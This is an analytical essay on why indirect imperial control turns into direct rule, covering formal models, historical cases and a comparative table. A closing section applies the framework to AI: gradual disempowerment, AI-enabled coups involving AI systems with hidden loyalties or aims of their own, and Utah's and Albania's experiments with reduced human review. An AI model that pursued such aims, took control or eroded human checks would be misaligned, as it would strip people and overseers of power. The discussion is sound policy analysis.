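At the best level of force, harming the agent slightly more costs the principal the same whether he uses more force or prolongs the punishment. The left side is the cost of using more force, where *A* is the principal's cost for one more unit of force and *g′(i\*)* is the extra harm that unit does to the agent. The right side is the cost of prolonging the punishment. Each extra period costs the principal *A·i\** in force and exposes him to larger disturbances, because he is worse than the agent at preventing them. The expected disturbances are *πₚ* when the principal does the job and *πₐ* when a hard-working agent does it, and *χ* is the principal's cost from a disturbance. In each extra period, the agent suffers the harm *g(i\*)* but saves *η*, his cost of effort.

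If effort becomes harder for the agent, for instance because his followers resent what he does for the foreigners, interventions become more frequent, harsher and shorter. In Robinson's terms, frequent punitive expeditions are a symptom of the agent's worsening bargain at home. If disturbances begin to do the principal more harm, or force becomes easier for him to use, interventions become harsher but less frequent.

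Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the pattern with early imperial Rome, which relied on client kings and tribes to help guard very long frontiers with fewer than 30 active legions, at most about 350,000 men including auxiliaries. In AD 9 Arminius, a noble of the Germanic Cherusci who held Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. Roman armies punished the tribes brutally from AD 14 to 16, until the emperor Tiberius recalled them and returned to managing the frontier through clients. Rome later made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci. Padró i Miquel and Yared find similar cycles in the Palestinian territories after 1993 and in Chechnya, but they offer these cases as illustrations of the model and do not claim that the governments chose the best level of force.

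The model makes a breakdown of collaboration harder to recognize. During cooperative periods the agent always works as hard as the principal wants, so any punishment is for bad luck. The principal still has to punish, or the agent would have no reason to try. An intervention after a riot may therefore be a normal part of an arrangement that both sides expect to continue. To show that collaboration had failed, a historian would need other evidence, such as signs that the ruler could no longer collect taxes after the troops left.

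In the model, the principal takes over permanently when more force would hurt the agent too little to justify using it. The only effective punishment left is for the principal to do the job himself indefinitely. This might apply to a collaborator who has already lost his revenue and followers and so has little more to lose.

In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the principal can also make a permanent concession, such as independence. He never does so if direct control would leave him better off, and he does so at once if even the best indirect control would leave him worse off. Otherwise, he concedes as a reward for a long quiet period. The option to concede also makes interventions shorter and more frequent, because the principal has less to gain from restoring cooperation. The Gold Coast doesn't fit the idea of a reward for quiet, since Britain began to give up power there after riots and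 a general strike. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that wars of decolonization fit their model badly.

Padró i Miquel and Yared let the principal in their model dismiss the agent. If the loss from replacing an agent is below a certain threshold, the principal only replaces agents, and above it he only uses force. Real governments often do both at once, as Russia did in Chechnya. Padró i Miquel and Yared think the model does not produce this combination because all its agents are identical.

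Their model assumes that conditions never change, so it can't explain how indirect control begins or why it ends. But it does explain how an outside power can repeatedly invade a country and leave without ever wanting to govern it. According to UC San Diego's list of Lake's publications, Lake and Eli Berman later edited *Proxy Wars*, a book on the use of local agents to suppress violence. They wrote one of its chapters with Padró i Miquel and Yared.

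### Strong societies and indirect rule

In these models, the collaborator's society matters only through costs and probabilities. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues, 2011) argues that the society's political organization has a large and lasting effect. The more centralized a society is, the more indirectly a dominant power tends to rule it, other things being equal. The paper tests this idea on the age of imperialism and on relations between national and lower governments in modern states.

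Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) summarize the reasoning as the "conservation of institutions", meaning that a conqueror who finds a working state is likely to use it. An outside power that deals with a king who has his own tax collectors needs one bargain instead of hundreds, which keeps the cost of governing low. The contrast between the emirates of Northern Nigeria and the Igbo villages of the south-east fits this reasoning, as does Gallagher and Robinson's remark that Britain turned to formal rule in tropical Africa partly because the region lacked large, strong states.

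The colonizer's habits also mattered. The African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change* reports that two-thirds of precolonial African states in British colonies kept an indigenous ruler throughout the colonial period, compared with one-third in French colonies. Carl Müller-Crepon's 2020 article, as summarized by PoliSciData, found that the British administered centralized societies less directly and left more authority to their chiefs. The French did not follow this pattern, and often didn't rule indirectly even where a centralized society made it possible. Richens thought the two empires differed less in practice. Both views could be right, since French officials might depose a dynasty and still need chiefs to collect taxes.

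This research is more about how a power rules than whether it takes over. Central institutions can also make takeover easier, because the new ruler inherits ministries and tax registers, as the British did in Egypt.

Indirect rule sometimes ends because the ruler no longer needs the collaborator's help. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, found that the groups ruled more indirectly where the village chief had more power over the villagers than they did. The chief collected taxes for the group and persuaded villagers to accept the group. Over time, his success as a collaborator made him dispensable, as the group collected more taxes itself and took over his work of settling disputes. This is the case in the last row of the worked example, where direct rule becomes cheaper while the collaborators stay reliable.

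Garfias and Sellars (2017) describe such a change in colonial Mexico. Spain first controlled its conquests through the *encomienda*, which gave members of the colonial elite the right to take taxes and labour from the local population. When disease and hardship had killed most of that population, the Crown had less reason to fear a rebellion and so depended less on these elites. Garfias and Sellars found that the population collapse did more to bring about direct rule where the threat of rebellion had been especially high. It also did more where the elites could earn good money in other ways, presumably because they had less reason to defend their privileges.

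Both studies found direct rule replacing indirect rule where the local intermediaries had not failed, which Robinson's theory does not predict. Neither study is about annexing an independent state, however. Spain already claimed sovereignty over Mexico, and the Congolese groups controlled villages.

### Pride, mistakes and other people's money

Governments may keep fighting for a territory because leaving would humiliate them. Portugal's wars in Africa, for example, are hard to explain by the value of the colonies alone. A modeller can add prestige to the stake, but nobody can measure prestige well enough beforehand to predict what a government will do, and adding it afterwards would explain any decision.

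The models also depend on the outside power knowing roughly what each choice will cost. Gladstone's ministers expected to restore the khedive and withdraw, but the British stayed for decades. The ministers had compared indirect control with a short expedition, when the real alternative was an occupation. Their information came largely from officials in Cairo who had their own posts and reputations to protect. Lake titled the chapter on Iraq in *Proxy Wars* "Principal Failure", so even scholars who use such models don't assume that the stronger side always performs its role well.

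Officials of the outside power also often disagreed with one another. Governors in India annexed territory against London's instructions, and John Stevens landed marines in Honolulu on his own initiative. An official on the spot who expects promotion for a conquest, and pays none of its cost, weighs it differently from treasury officials at home.

The same applies to private groups. Suppose that merchants and investors hold half of the stake of 100 in the worked example but pay only 1 per cent of the governance cost through their taxes. Reliable indirect control costs them 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 = 15.1, and direct rule costs them 0.05 × 50 + 0.6 = 3.1. They would want a takeover even when it left the country as a whole worse off, as Hobson complained in 1902.

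People who came under foreign rule usually paid part of its cost. Lake uses the term "governance cost" for what the dominant state pays. If that state taxes its new subjects enough to cover half of the 60 that direct rule costs, its own share falls to 30 and takeover becomes its cheapest choice, as in the last row of the table. The total cost is still 60, but half of it now falls on people who had no part in the decision.

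Iyer's comparison of directly ruled India with the princely states suggests that some of these costs long outlasted the empire. Gasparyan (2023), in *Indirect Rule and Public Goods Provision*, notes that studies of indirect rule's lasting effects conflict, and argues that colonial officials were supervised more strictly than the princes because the officials had to extract resources for their superiors. Such supervision could make an official collect taxes efficiently but give him no reason to build schools.

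Calling the relationship a bargain can hide costs of this kind. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a conference paper, warns that calling some powerful states benevolent because others consent to their leadership plays down their coercion, while calling them coercive can understate that consent. Lake's finding that subordinate states spend less on defence shows that their governments save money, but not whether the opposition, which lost power because of outside support for its rivals, would have accepted the exchange.

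## Other explanations of takeover

Breakdown of collaboration is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. The United States annexed Hawaii while Hawaii's government was cooperating fully. Argentina's default of 1890 and the Chinese revolution of 1911 were serious breakdowns, but no foreign power took over either country. Breakdown could still make takeover more likely, unless other causes explain the same events better.

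### Getting there before a rival

In a pre-emptive takeover, a government claims a territory because it expects another power to claim it if it doesn't. This can happen even when the government's arrangements with local rulers are working well.

The rulers of Duala, a trading town on the coast of Cameroon, began asking for British government in 1879. British merchants already traded there, and the British government was slow to take on the expense. It changed its mind when it feared that France would annex the coast and tax British goods. The consul Edward Hewett arrived in July 1884 to accept the offer, but a German envoy had signed a treaty and raised the German flag a few days earlier. That summer Hewett also collected treaties of protection from rulers in the Niger delta, where Britain declared a protectorate in 1885. The Duala rulers had for years wanted help settling disputes, so local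 conditions don't explain why Britain hurried in 1884.

In *The Imperialism Of Jackals*, Clarence-Smith argues that the identity of the rival mattered. A British mine owner needed a government to protect his property, but not necessarily Britain's. British investors did well in German South West Africa, as did German investors in South African gold. Less developed powers such as Portugal, Spain and Italy could not compete on open terms, so their cotton mill owners and shipowners wanted colonies behind tariffs. He argues that this drew the stronger powers into claiming territory to keep it open. The argument fits Britain's fear of French tariffs in West Africa, although he places France on the borderline between the two groups. It doesn't explain why Germany, an advanced economy, claimed three African territories in 1884.

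Fear of a rival was not always enough to bring about a takeover. In 1897, after Hawaii turned away more than a thousand Japanese immigrants, Japan sent a warship to Honolulu and protested against the American annexation treaty. Supporters stressed the danger from Japan but could not get the treaty through the Senate.

### Officials on the frontier

In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion*, the historian John Galbraith (1960) looked to governors and commanders in India, Malaya and South Africa to explain why the empire kept growing when London disliked paying for it. A governor had to protect his colony from raids and wars across its border. He had troops, and a reply from London could take months. If he annexed the troublesome district, the colony acquired a new border, often with new trouble beyond it.

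In September 1873 the colonial secretary asked Sir Andrew Clarke, the new governor of Britain's settlements on the Malay coast, to report on whether to station British officers in the Malay states. In Perak, one of these states, rival groups of Chinese tin miners were fighting and several princes claimed the throne. In January 1874, before he had reported, Clarke recognized one claimant as sultan, and the claimant agreed to accept a British Resident. Malays killed the first Resident in November 1875, and Britain sent troops.

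In Galbraith's account, as in Robinson's theory, local disorder starts the process. But the governor in Galbraith's account may never have had a bargain with his neighbours, and their disorder leads to annexation because he is free to act.

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson measured how often this freedom mattered by examining 251 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which great powers took territory by coercion and meant to keep it. In 55 of them, or 22 per cent, agents on the spot had acted without authority from the capital, and their government then kept what they had taken. These cases include Sind in 1843, Lower Burma in 1852, western Malaya in 1874 and Manchuria in 1932. Galbraith notes that Richard Cobden blamed a Burmese war on a naval officer who had allegedly ignored the governor-general's instructions.

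Agents acted without authority in 38 per cent of the cases where the territory had no telegraph station, and in 8 per cent where it had one. After Anderson allowed for date, distance and other differences, the gap was still 23 percentage points. Unauthorized expansion was also rarer where it risked a quarrel with another strong state, though this result depended heavily on cases in sub-Saharan Africa.

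This is good evidence that distance from the capital gave officials the power to expand an empire, but weaker evidence for the turbulent frontier explanation, because Anderson did not record whether there was disorder across the border. Central governments had also authorized more than three-quarters of the acquisitions. Awadh, Egypt and Hawaii are not among the 55.

### The City of London

P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins looked for the cause of takeover in the British economy. Hopkins (1988) summarizes their argument in *British Imperialism*. The bankers and merchants of the City of London lived close to the government and had social ties to it that northern manufacturers lacked. Cain and Hopkins called these bankers and merchants "gentlemanly capitalists" and thought their interests shaped British policy overseas more than those of industry did.

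Canada and Australia are among their best evidence. Both raised tariffs on British manufactures when they needed money to pay their debts, but London's influence survived because they kept borrowing there. Hopkins argues that Britain fiercely defended its growing financial commitments in Egypt and South Africa, while its claims across the tropical middle of Africa owed more to older manufacturing interests, with some financial speculation in the east. He regards most crises on distant frontiers as "symptoms, not causes, of imperialism".

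This does more to explain which countries mattered to Britain than when Britain took them over. British investors had a lot of money in Argentina, which Britain never ruled. Hopkins attributes this to the Argentine elite, which followed the rules of international finance because it admired British values and respected British power. If so, the cooperation of local people made direct rule unnecessary, which fits Robinson's argument.

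Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, argued that the type of investment mattered, and that colonial rule was likely where the income was easy to seize or protect and one power could protect it alone. A mine fits this description better than a government bond, whose holders may live in several countries and have to act together. Egypt is hard to reconcile with this argument, since Britain occupied it alone although its bondholders were international. Yackee, in an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (2022), rejects Frieden's argument for French Africa. He finds that investors there neither faced nor perceived the danger that colonial rule was supposed to remove. He thinks French policy, material conditions and the economic beliefs of the time explain the investment better.

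### A gap in power

The economic historian David Landes (1981) argued that historians should study the distribution of power to explain when and how far empires spread. He thought the search for motives was largely irrelevant. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* restates his 1961 argument that a large difference in power is an "invitation and temptation" to exploit it. Somebody will always do so, and there will always be a justification, whether greed or altruism.

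Landes's argument easily explains Britain's restraint towards the United States and Russia, which were too strong to conquer. It is much less useful for explaining when takeovers happened, since the United States could have overpowered Hawaii at almost any point in the fifty years before it annexed the islands. A gap in power shows which countries were vulnerable, but many of them kept their independence for decades.

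In *Empires*, Michael Doyle tried to combine these explanations. He argued that neither the metropole, the periphery nor the international system could explain takeover alone. The metropole had to be strong and united enough to act, and its merchants, missionaries or settlers had to carry its influence abroad. The peripheral society had to be too weak or divided to resist. Relations among the great powers then affected whether control stayed informal. The scramble of the 1880s came when competition among the powers was growing and foreign contact had already weakened many governments in Africa and Asia.

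Doyle's account fits Egypt better than any single-cause explanation, since the khedive's loss of authority, the views of British ministers and the French withdrawal all mattered there. But like Robinson's 1986 essay, it allows for so many causes that it needs testing on countries where some of them were present but takeover did not follow.

### Siam between two empires

Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, signed a treaty with King Mongkut of Siam, now Thailand, in April 1855. It limited import duties to 3 per cent, ended most royal trading monopolies and placed British subjects under the jurisdiction of their own consul. Other Western states soon obtained similar terms, and Siam did not regain control of its tariffs for about seventy years.

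Siam's monarchy gave foreign merchants what they wanted and grew stronger at home. Rice exports boomed, and taxes on opium, spirits and gambling replaced much of the lost revenue. Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn put salaried officials in charge of the provinces, hired advisers from several countries and avoided foreign loans until 1905. Siam supports Robinson's theory because collaboration worked and Britain did not take over.

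But Siam also lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the Chao Phraya valley, the heart of the country, but they kept taking its outlying territories. France gained more land in 1904 and 1907. In 1909 Britain acquired Siam's rights over four Malay states in exchange for lending it money for a railway and giving up some legal privileges. Clarence-Smith quotes Chulalongkorn as admitting in 1891 that "we have no particular interest in the states".

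Burma had also lain between the two empires. Its last king, Thibaw, sought French support, and his government imposed a huge fine on a British timber company. Britain invaded in November 1885 and annexed what was left of the kingdom. France's approach thus led to annexation in Burma but to a guarantee in Siam. Siam may have survived because it had kept its bargain with Britain, or because by 1896 Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies.

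### The Ottoman debt administration

In the Ottoman Empire the bargain did break down. The government defaulted in 1875 and then lost a war with Russia. In 1878 the European powers, meeting at Berlin, recommended an international commission to supervise Ottoman finances. In *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010), Birdal argues that the Ottomans negotiated directly with their bondholders mainly to escape this commission, whose members would have answered to foreign governments.

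A decree of December 1881 reduced the defaulted Ottoman debt, including arrears of interest, from about £253 million to £106 million. In return, a council representing the bondholders took over the salt and tobacco monopolies and taxes on stamps, spirits, fish and silk until the debt was paid off. Birdal estimates that these provided more than a third of state revenue, while Tunçer estimates more than a quarter. Bondholders' associations appointed the council members, and governments influenced their choice. But members sometimes opposed their own governments' policies because the bondholders' income depended on the Ottoman economy. The council set up an institute to teach silk growers Louis Pasteur's method of controlling silkworm disease. The council's silk revenue rose tenfold between 1881–82 and 1907–08.

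The arrangement gave the Sultan cheaper credit and someone else to take the blame, since tobacco growers directed their protests at the company that ran the monopoly. Ottoman governments had long let private contractors collect taxes, so giving the work to outsiders was less of a break with past practice than it may seem.

Creditors had less reason to want a takeover of the Ottoman Empire once they controlled the revenue. Rivalry among the great powers also discouraged one. Britain and France wanted the empire as a barrier against Russia, and any power that tried to seize its centre could have started a European war. They were less careful about its edges, where Britain took control of Cyprus and Egypt, and France took control of Tunisia.

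### The cases compared

| Case | What the outsider wanted | Intermediaries | What disturbed the bargain | Rival near? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awadh, 1801–56 | Money, soldiers, a secure frontier | Nawabs, later kings | Loss of land and authority; a new British policy | No | Annexation |
| Argentina, 1890–93 | Debt payments, open trade | Landowners and ministers | Default and revolt | No strong one | Independence; new debt terms |
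| Egypt, 1876–82 | Debt payments, the canal | The khedive | Creditors' demands, then an army revolt | France, which withdrew | Occupation |
| Hawaii, 1887–98 | Pearl Harbor, exclusion of rivals | Settlers | The 1890 tariff; the queen's plans | Japan, by 1897 | Annexation |
| China, 1911–12 | Debt payments, open ports | Qing officials, the Customs Service | Revolution | Several | Foreign custody of customs revenue |
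| Dominican Republic, 1905–16 | Debt payments, exclusion of Europe | Presidents | Civil war and new debts | Europeans, busy with war | Occupation until 1924 |
| Siam, 1855–1909 | Low duties, later a buffer | The monarchy | Border disputes with France | Britain and France | Independence; loss of outlying lands |
| Ottoman Empire, 1875–1914 | Debt payments, a barrier to Russia | The Sultan's government | Default and war | Several | Foreign control of some revenues |
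| Gold Coast, 1948–57 | Cocoa earnings, order | Chiefs, then Nkrumah's party | Tree-cutting, prices, riots | No | British withdrawal |

The Gold Coast was already a colony, so it can't help explain takeover. Of the other eight cases, five had a clear breakdown: Argentina, Egypt, China, the Dominican Republic and the Ottoman Empire. Takeover followed in two of these five. It also happened in Awadh and Hawaii, two of the three cases without a clear breakdown. If misgovernment in Awadh counts as a breakdown, takeover happened in three of the six cases with a breakdown and one of the two without. Either way, these cases don't suggest that breakdown made takeover more likely.

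Rivalry fits the four takeovers better, but not in the way pre-emption would suggest, because all four happened where one power could act without much fear of another. In China, Siam and the Ottoman Empire, where several strong powers watched one another, the centre of each country stayed independent. Rivals probably hurried to claim places like Cameroon because a treaty and a flag were enough. They were more careful where a takeover needed an army and might start a war.

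### The missing countries

Eight cases that historians already argue about are not a fair sample. A list of only annexed countries would be worse, because it would leave out the countries where collaboration broke down without a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign powers had strong influence in 100 countries and took over 20, and that collaboration had broken down in 15 of those 20. Whether this supports Robinson depends on the 80 countries that stayed independent. If collaboration had also broken down in 60 of them, the takeover rate would be 20 per cent both with a breakdown (15 of 75) and without one (5 of 25), so breakdown would have made no difference. If it had broken down in only 8 of the 80, the rates would be 65 per cent with a breakdown and about 6 per cent without one, which would support him.

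The surviving records make this bias worse. Officials who wanted a takeover had good reason to report disorder, as they did in Egypt, while crises that didn't lead to a takeover left fewer records. Anderson excluded failed expansions largely because, when a government disowned what its agent had seized, the episode often disappeared from the histories. His figures therefore compare two kinds of successful expansion and can't show what made expansion succeed.

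Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, compared 92 non-European countries that Western European powers had colonized with 19 that they had not, including Thailand, Turkey, China and Japan. They estimated how a country's chance of being colonized varied with its early development, distance from Europe, latitude and exposure to malaria. They measured early development by how long a society had practiced agriculture and had a state, and by its technology in 1500.

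Societies that were more developed in 1500 were less likely to be colonized, and those that were colonized tended to be colonized later. Countries further from Europe or from the equator were also less likely to become colonies. A given distance overland reduced the chance 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea. Malaria delayed colonization but had no clear effect on whether it happened. Together these factors accounted for a little over half of the variation in which countries became colonies, and early development alone for about a quarter. In the published version, *Who Was Colonized and When?* (2015), the results for early development held up better than those for geography and disease when the sample of countries changed.

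These findings support Landes, because the societies closest to Europe in organization and technology were the hardest to colonize. They are also compatible with Robinson, since an old state could offer foreigners a ruler whose orders people obeyed. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it has no measure of whether a government was keeping its bargains in the years before a takeover. It also doesn't distinguish informal empire from independence. For example, it counts Argentina as colonized because Spain once ruled it, whatever influence Britain had there later.

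## When AI influence through human institutions would become direct control

The foreign powers in the historical cases sent so few of their own people that they needed local help both before and after a takeover. Some researchers think advanced AI could make such help unnecessary. At present an AI system usually influences a government or a hospital by advising someone with the authority to act, but later it might act without that person.

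The arguments about AI below come from published work, and the facts about Utah and Albania come from official documents and news reports. The comparison with Robinson's theory, the three routes to direct control and the four thresholds are untested inferences from the historical cases.

### Why institutions that need people serve them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections.

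A government needs taxes, so it has a reason to keep its citizens productive. It needs soldiers and police, so it can't go too far in antagonizing the groups they come from. Its officials apply the law with some discretion, and its security forces can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its secret police. If AI systems produced most of the taxable income, watched the streets and processed the paperwork, the government would lose much of its reason to listen to its citizens, and they would lose their means of making it listen.

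Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can pay off key supporters without taxing everyone else. They argue that competition is enough to bring it about, even if no AI system wants power, because a company or army that keeps slower human staff will lose to one that doesn't. Rulers may also like officials who take no bribes and never build a following of their own.

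In the milder outcome they describe, citizens still vote and politicians still formally decide, but the politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law means. Such a country would resemble one under informal empire, legally sovereign but with many of its important decisions made elsewhere.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from a similar premise in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but they worry that a few people could use AI to seize a country. In a summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they note that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out government business. A general planning a coup has to persuade many people to join or at least stand aside, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody.

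An AI workforce could remove that obstacle in three ways. Its developers might build it to obey one leader of an institution instead of the law or the institution's rules. Somebody might give it a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are most likely to try this, and that it could happen in established democracies too.

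### Criticisms and replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The technical half has held up well so far. But a capable AI system does not displace anyone until somebody gives it the job, and governments can limit or withdraw permission to do so.

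Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in a 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. Owners could then ask their systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues had argued in the paper that obedient systems would not be enough. A company could use an obedient AI to lobby for weaker rules, and a manager who refused to replace staff would lose out to one who agreed.

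This reply is convincing about workers and voters, who may own little AI, but less so about the owners of AI systems, who would keep a good deal of power as long as their systems obeyed them. Greenblatt's objection therefore does little to rule out the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to act on them, which makes the two dangers harder to separate. But the reader adds that if an AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, this would be evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient.

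Another objection is that institutions have often depended on people and still treated them badly. Hawaii's planters needed labourers to grow sugar, yet the police arrested workers who left before their contracts ended. The planters' dependence protected workers only as far as they could withhold their work. Norway, by contrast, remained a democracy after becoming a major oil producer. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so laws and habits can evidently outlast the economic need that may have helped to produce them. Neither example refutes Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but both suggest that dependence on people is one protection among several.

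### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must do this with the agency that regulates the industry. In January 2026 the office announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time.

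Not all doctors welcomed this. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter setting out their concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board was not a party to the agreement, which was between the AI office, the company and the state's licensing division, according to the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). By October the state had added three more pilots, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

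A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

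Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The biggest change comes after the hundredth patient, because doctors can no longer stop a prescription in advance and the patient may already be using the cream when they review it.

Checking 100 patients' cases can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 cases without an error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Weekly sampling also finds rare errors slowly. If, for example, 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong and a doctor checked 20 a week, the doctor would see at least one wrong prescription in only about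 18 per cent of weeks.

This may be a reasonable risk for acne creams, but it would be harder to defend if the state moved on to more dangerous drugs because the acne pilot had gone well.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, or state purchasing. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Rama told his party that "decisions on tenders will be taken outside the ministries" and that Diella would take them over, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. He said tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

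The legal documents gave Diella much less. The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. An article in the decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that the system had a real part in any decision.

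Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

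The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a program used to process procurement data, with no legal capacity or rights of its own, and as neither a constitutional official nor a ministry. The court decided that it could not review the disputed passages because they affected only the prime minister and set no general rule. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck them out, as Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports. The decrees therefore remain in force, but the court did not approve the idea of an AI minister and treated Diella as a tool of the human officials who use it.

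Most of the procurement system that Diella was supposed to run does not exist yet. In a later speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that the government was ready to start building it. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of technical requirements, the calculation of price limits and the assessment of bids. The government also announced that humans would still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes a plan for a human expert to review Diella's recommendations at every stage.

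Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the agency's director and deputy director faced charges but that nobody had yet been indicted. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

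An AI's legal title, like the legal status of a protectorate or an occupied state, is a poor guide to who decides. Utah has gone further than Albania towards direct control by AI, because its system can already issue a prescription that no doctor has approved, even though it has no title. Albania's AI "minister" has no power to award a contract.

### Finding the collaborators

Robinson's terms fit both cases, with some strain.

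| Part of the theory | Utah's acne pilot | Albania's planned procurement system |
|---|---|---|
| Party seeking influence | Nolla Health, through its AI | The prime minister, through Diella |
| Influence | The AI chooses a treatment | The AI helps write tenders and assess bids |
| Intermediaries | Reviewing physicians | Procurement experts |
| What they supply | A medical licence and patients' trust | Legal authority to approve a contract |
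| What they could gain | Payment, less routine work | Faster paperwork, protection from suspicion |
| Breakdown | They refuse to approve, or patients stop trusting their approval | They refuse the AI's recommendations, or courts and bidders reject their decisions |

The physicians, like Robinson's collaborators, have two bargains to keep. The company wants prompt approvals, while patients and the licensing authorities expect independent judgement. A doctor who blocked half the prescriptions would be of little use to the company, but one who approved everything might eventually lose the trust that made their approval valuable.

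However, the theory gives no warning of one likely failure, because Robinson defined breakdown from the outside power's point of view. A physician who signs every prescription without reading it delivers exactly what the company wants, so the arrangement is working by Robinson's definition, even though the patient has lost the protection the physician was there to provide.

### When the intermediaries fail or refuse

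AI could move from influence to direct control by three routes. The one closest to Robinson's theory begins when collaboration breaks down. If the reviewing physicians in Utah resigned in protest, the state could end the pilot, look for other physicians or let the AI prescribe without them. An outside power had much the same choices when a collaborator failed.

Rama's original argument for Diella was that tender decisions should be taken away from the ministries because the public did not trust officials to make them honestly. British officials made a similar argument about the king of Awadh's government. The weakness in both arguments is that whoever takes over has failings too. Moving decisions from ministries to software gives power to the people who build the software, choose its data and maintain it. Even if a court eventually clears the agency's directors, the charges against them show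 why somebody would still have to supervise the agency, however fairly its software awarded tenders.

Officials can also fail as collaborators by being too slow, even if none of them refuses to cooperate. If a government receives a million AI-written applications, its staff may be unable to read them all, although each employee works as well as before. The government might then let an AI decide the simple cases.

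### When acting directly becomes cheaper

Direct control can also replace influence even when the intermediaries remain perfectly reliable. In the worked example of imperial costs, cheaper administration was enough to cause a takeover.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost for AI to reach a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall.

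Cheaper AI makes it more attractive to replace a person who does the whole job. It does not automatically make it more attractive to remove a person who only checks the AI's work, because the employer pays for the AI in either case. The saving comes from the reviewer's time, and an employer who cares only about cost should remove the reviewer when

*cost of a human check > extra expected loss from unchecked errors*

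In an invented example, a reviewer's check costs $5 a case, and without it one more case in 1,000 goes wrong, at a cost of $3,000. Without the check, the expected loss rises by $3 a case, so removing the reviewer saves $2 a case, whether the AI costs 30 cents a case or almost nothing. If each mistake cost $10,000, the added loss would be $10 a case and the reviewer would be worth keeping.

Falling AI prices still put indirect pressure on human review. When AI costs a thirteenth as much, an organization can handle 13 times as many cases for the same money, and its human reviewers become the bottleneck. It can also afford to have a second AI check the first. If the second AI catches most of the errors a person would have caught, the human check prevents less damage and may no longer be worth its $5 cost.

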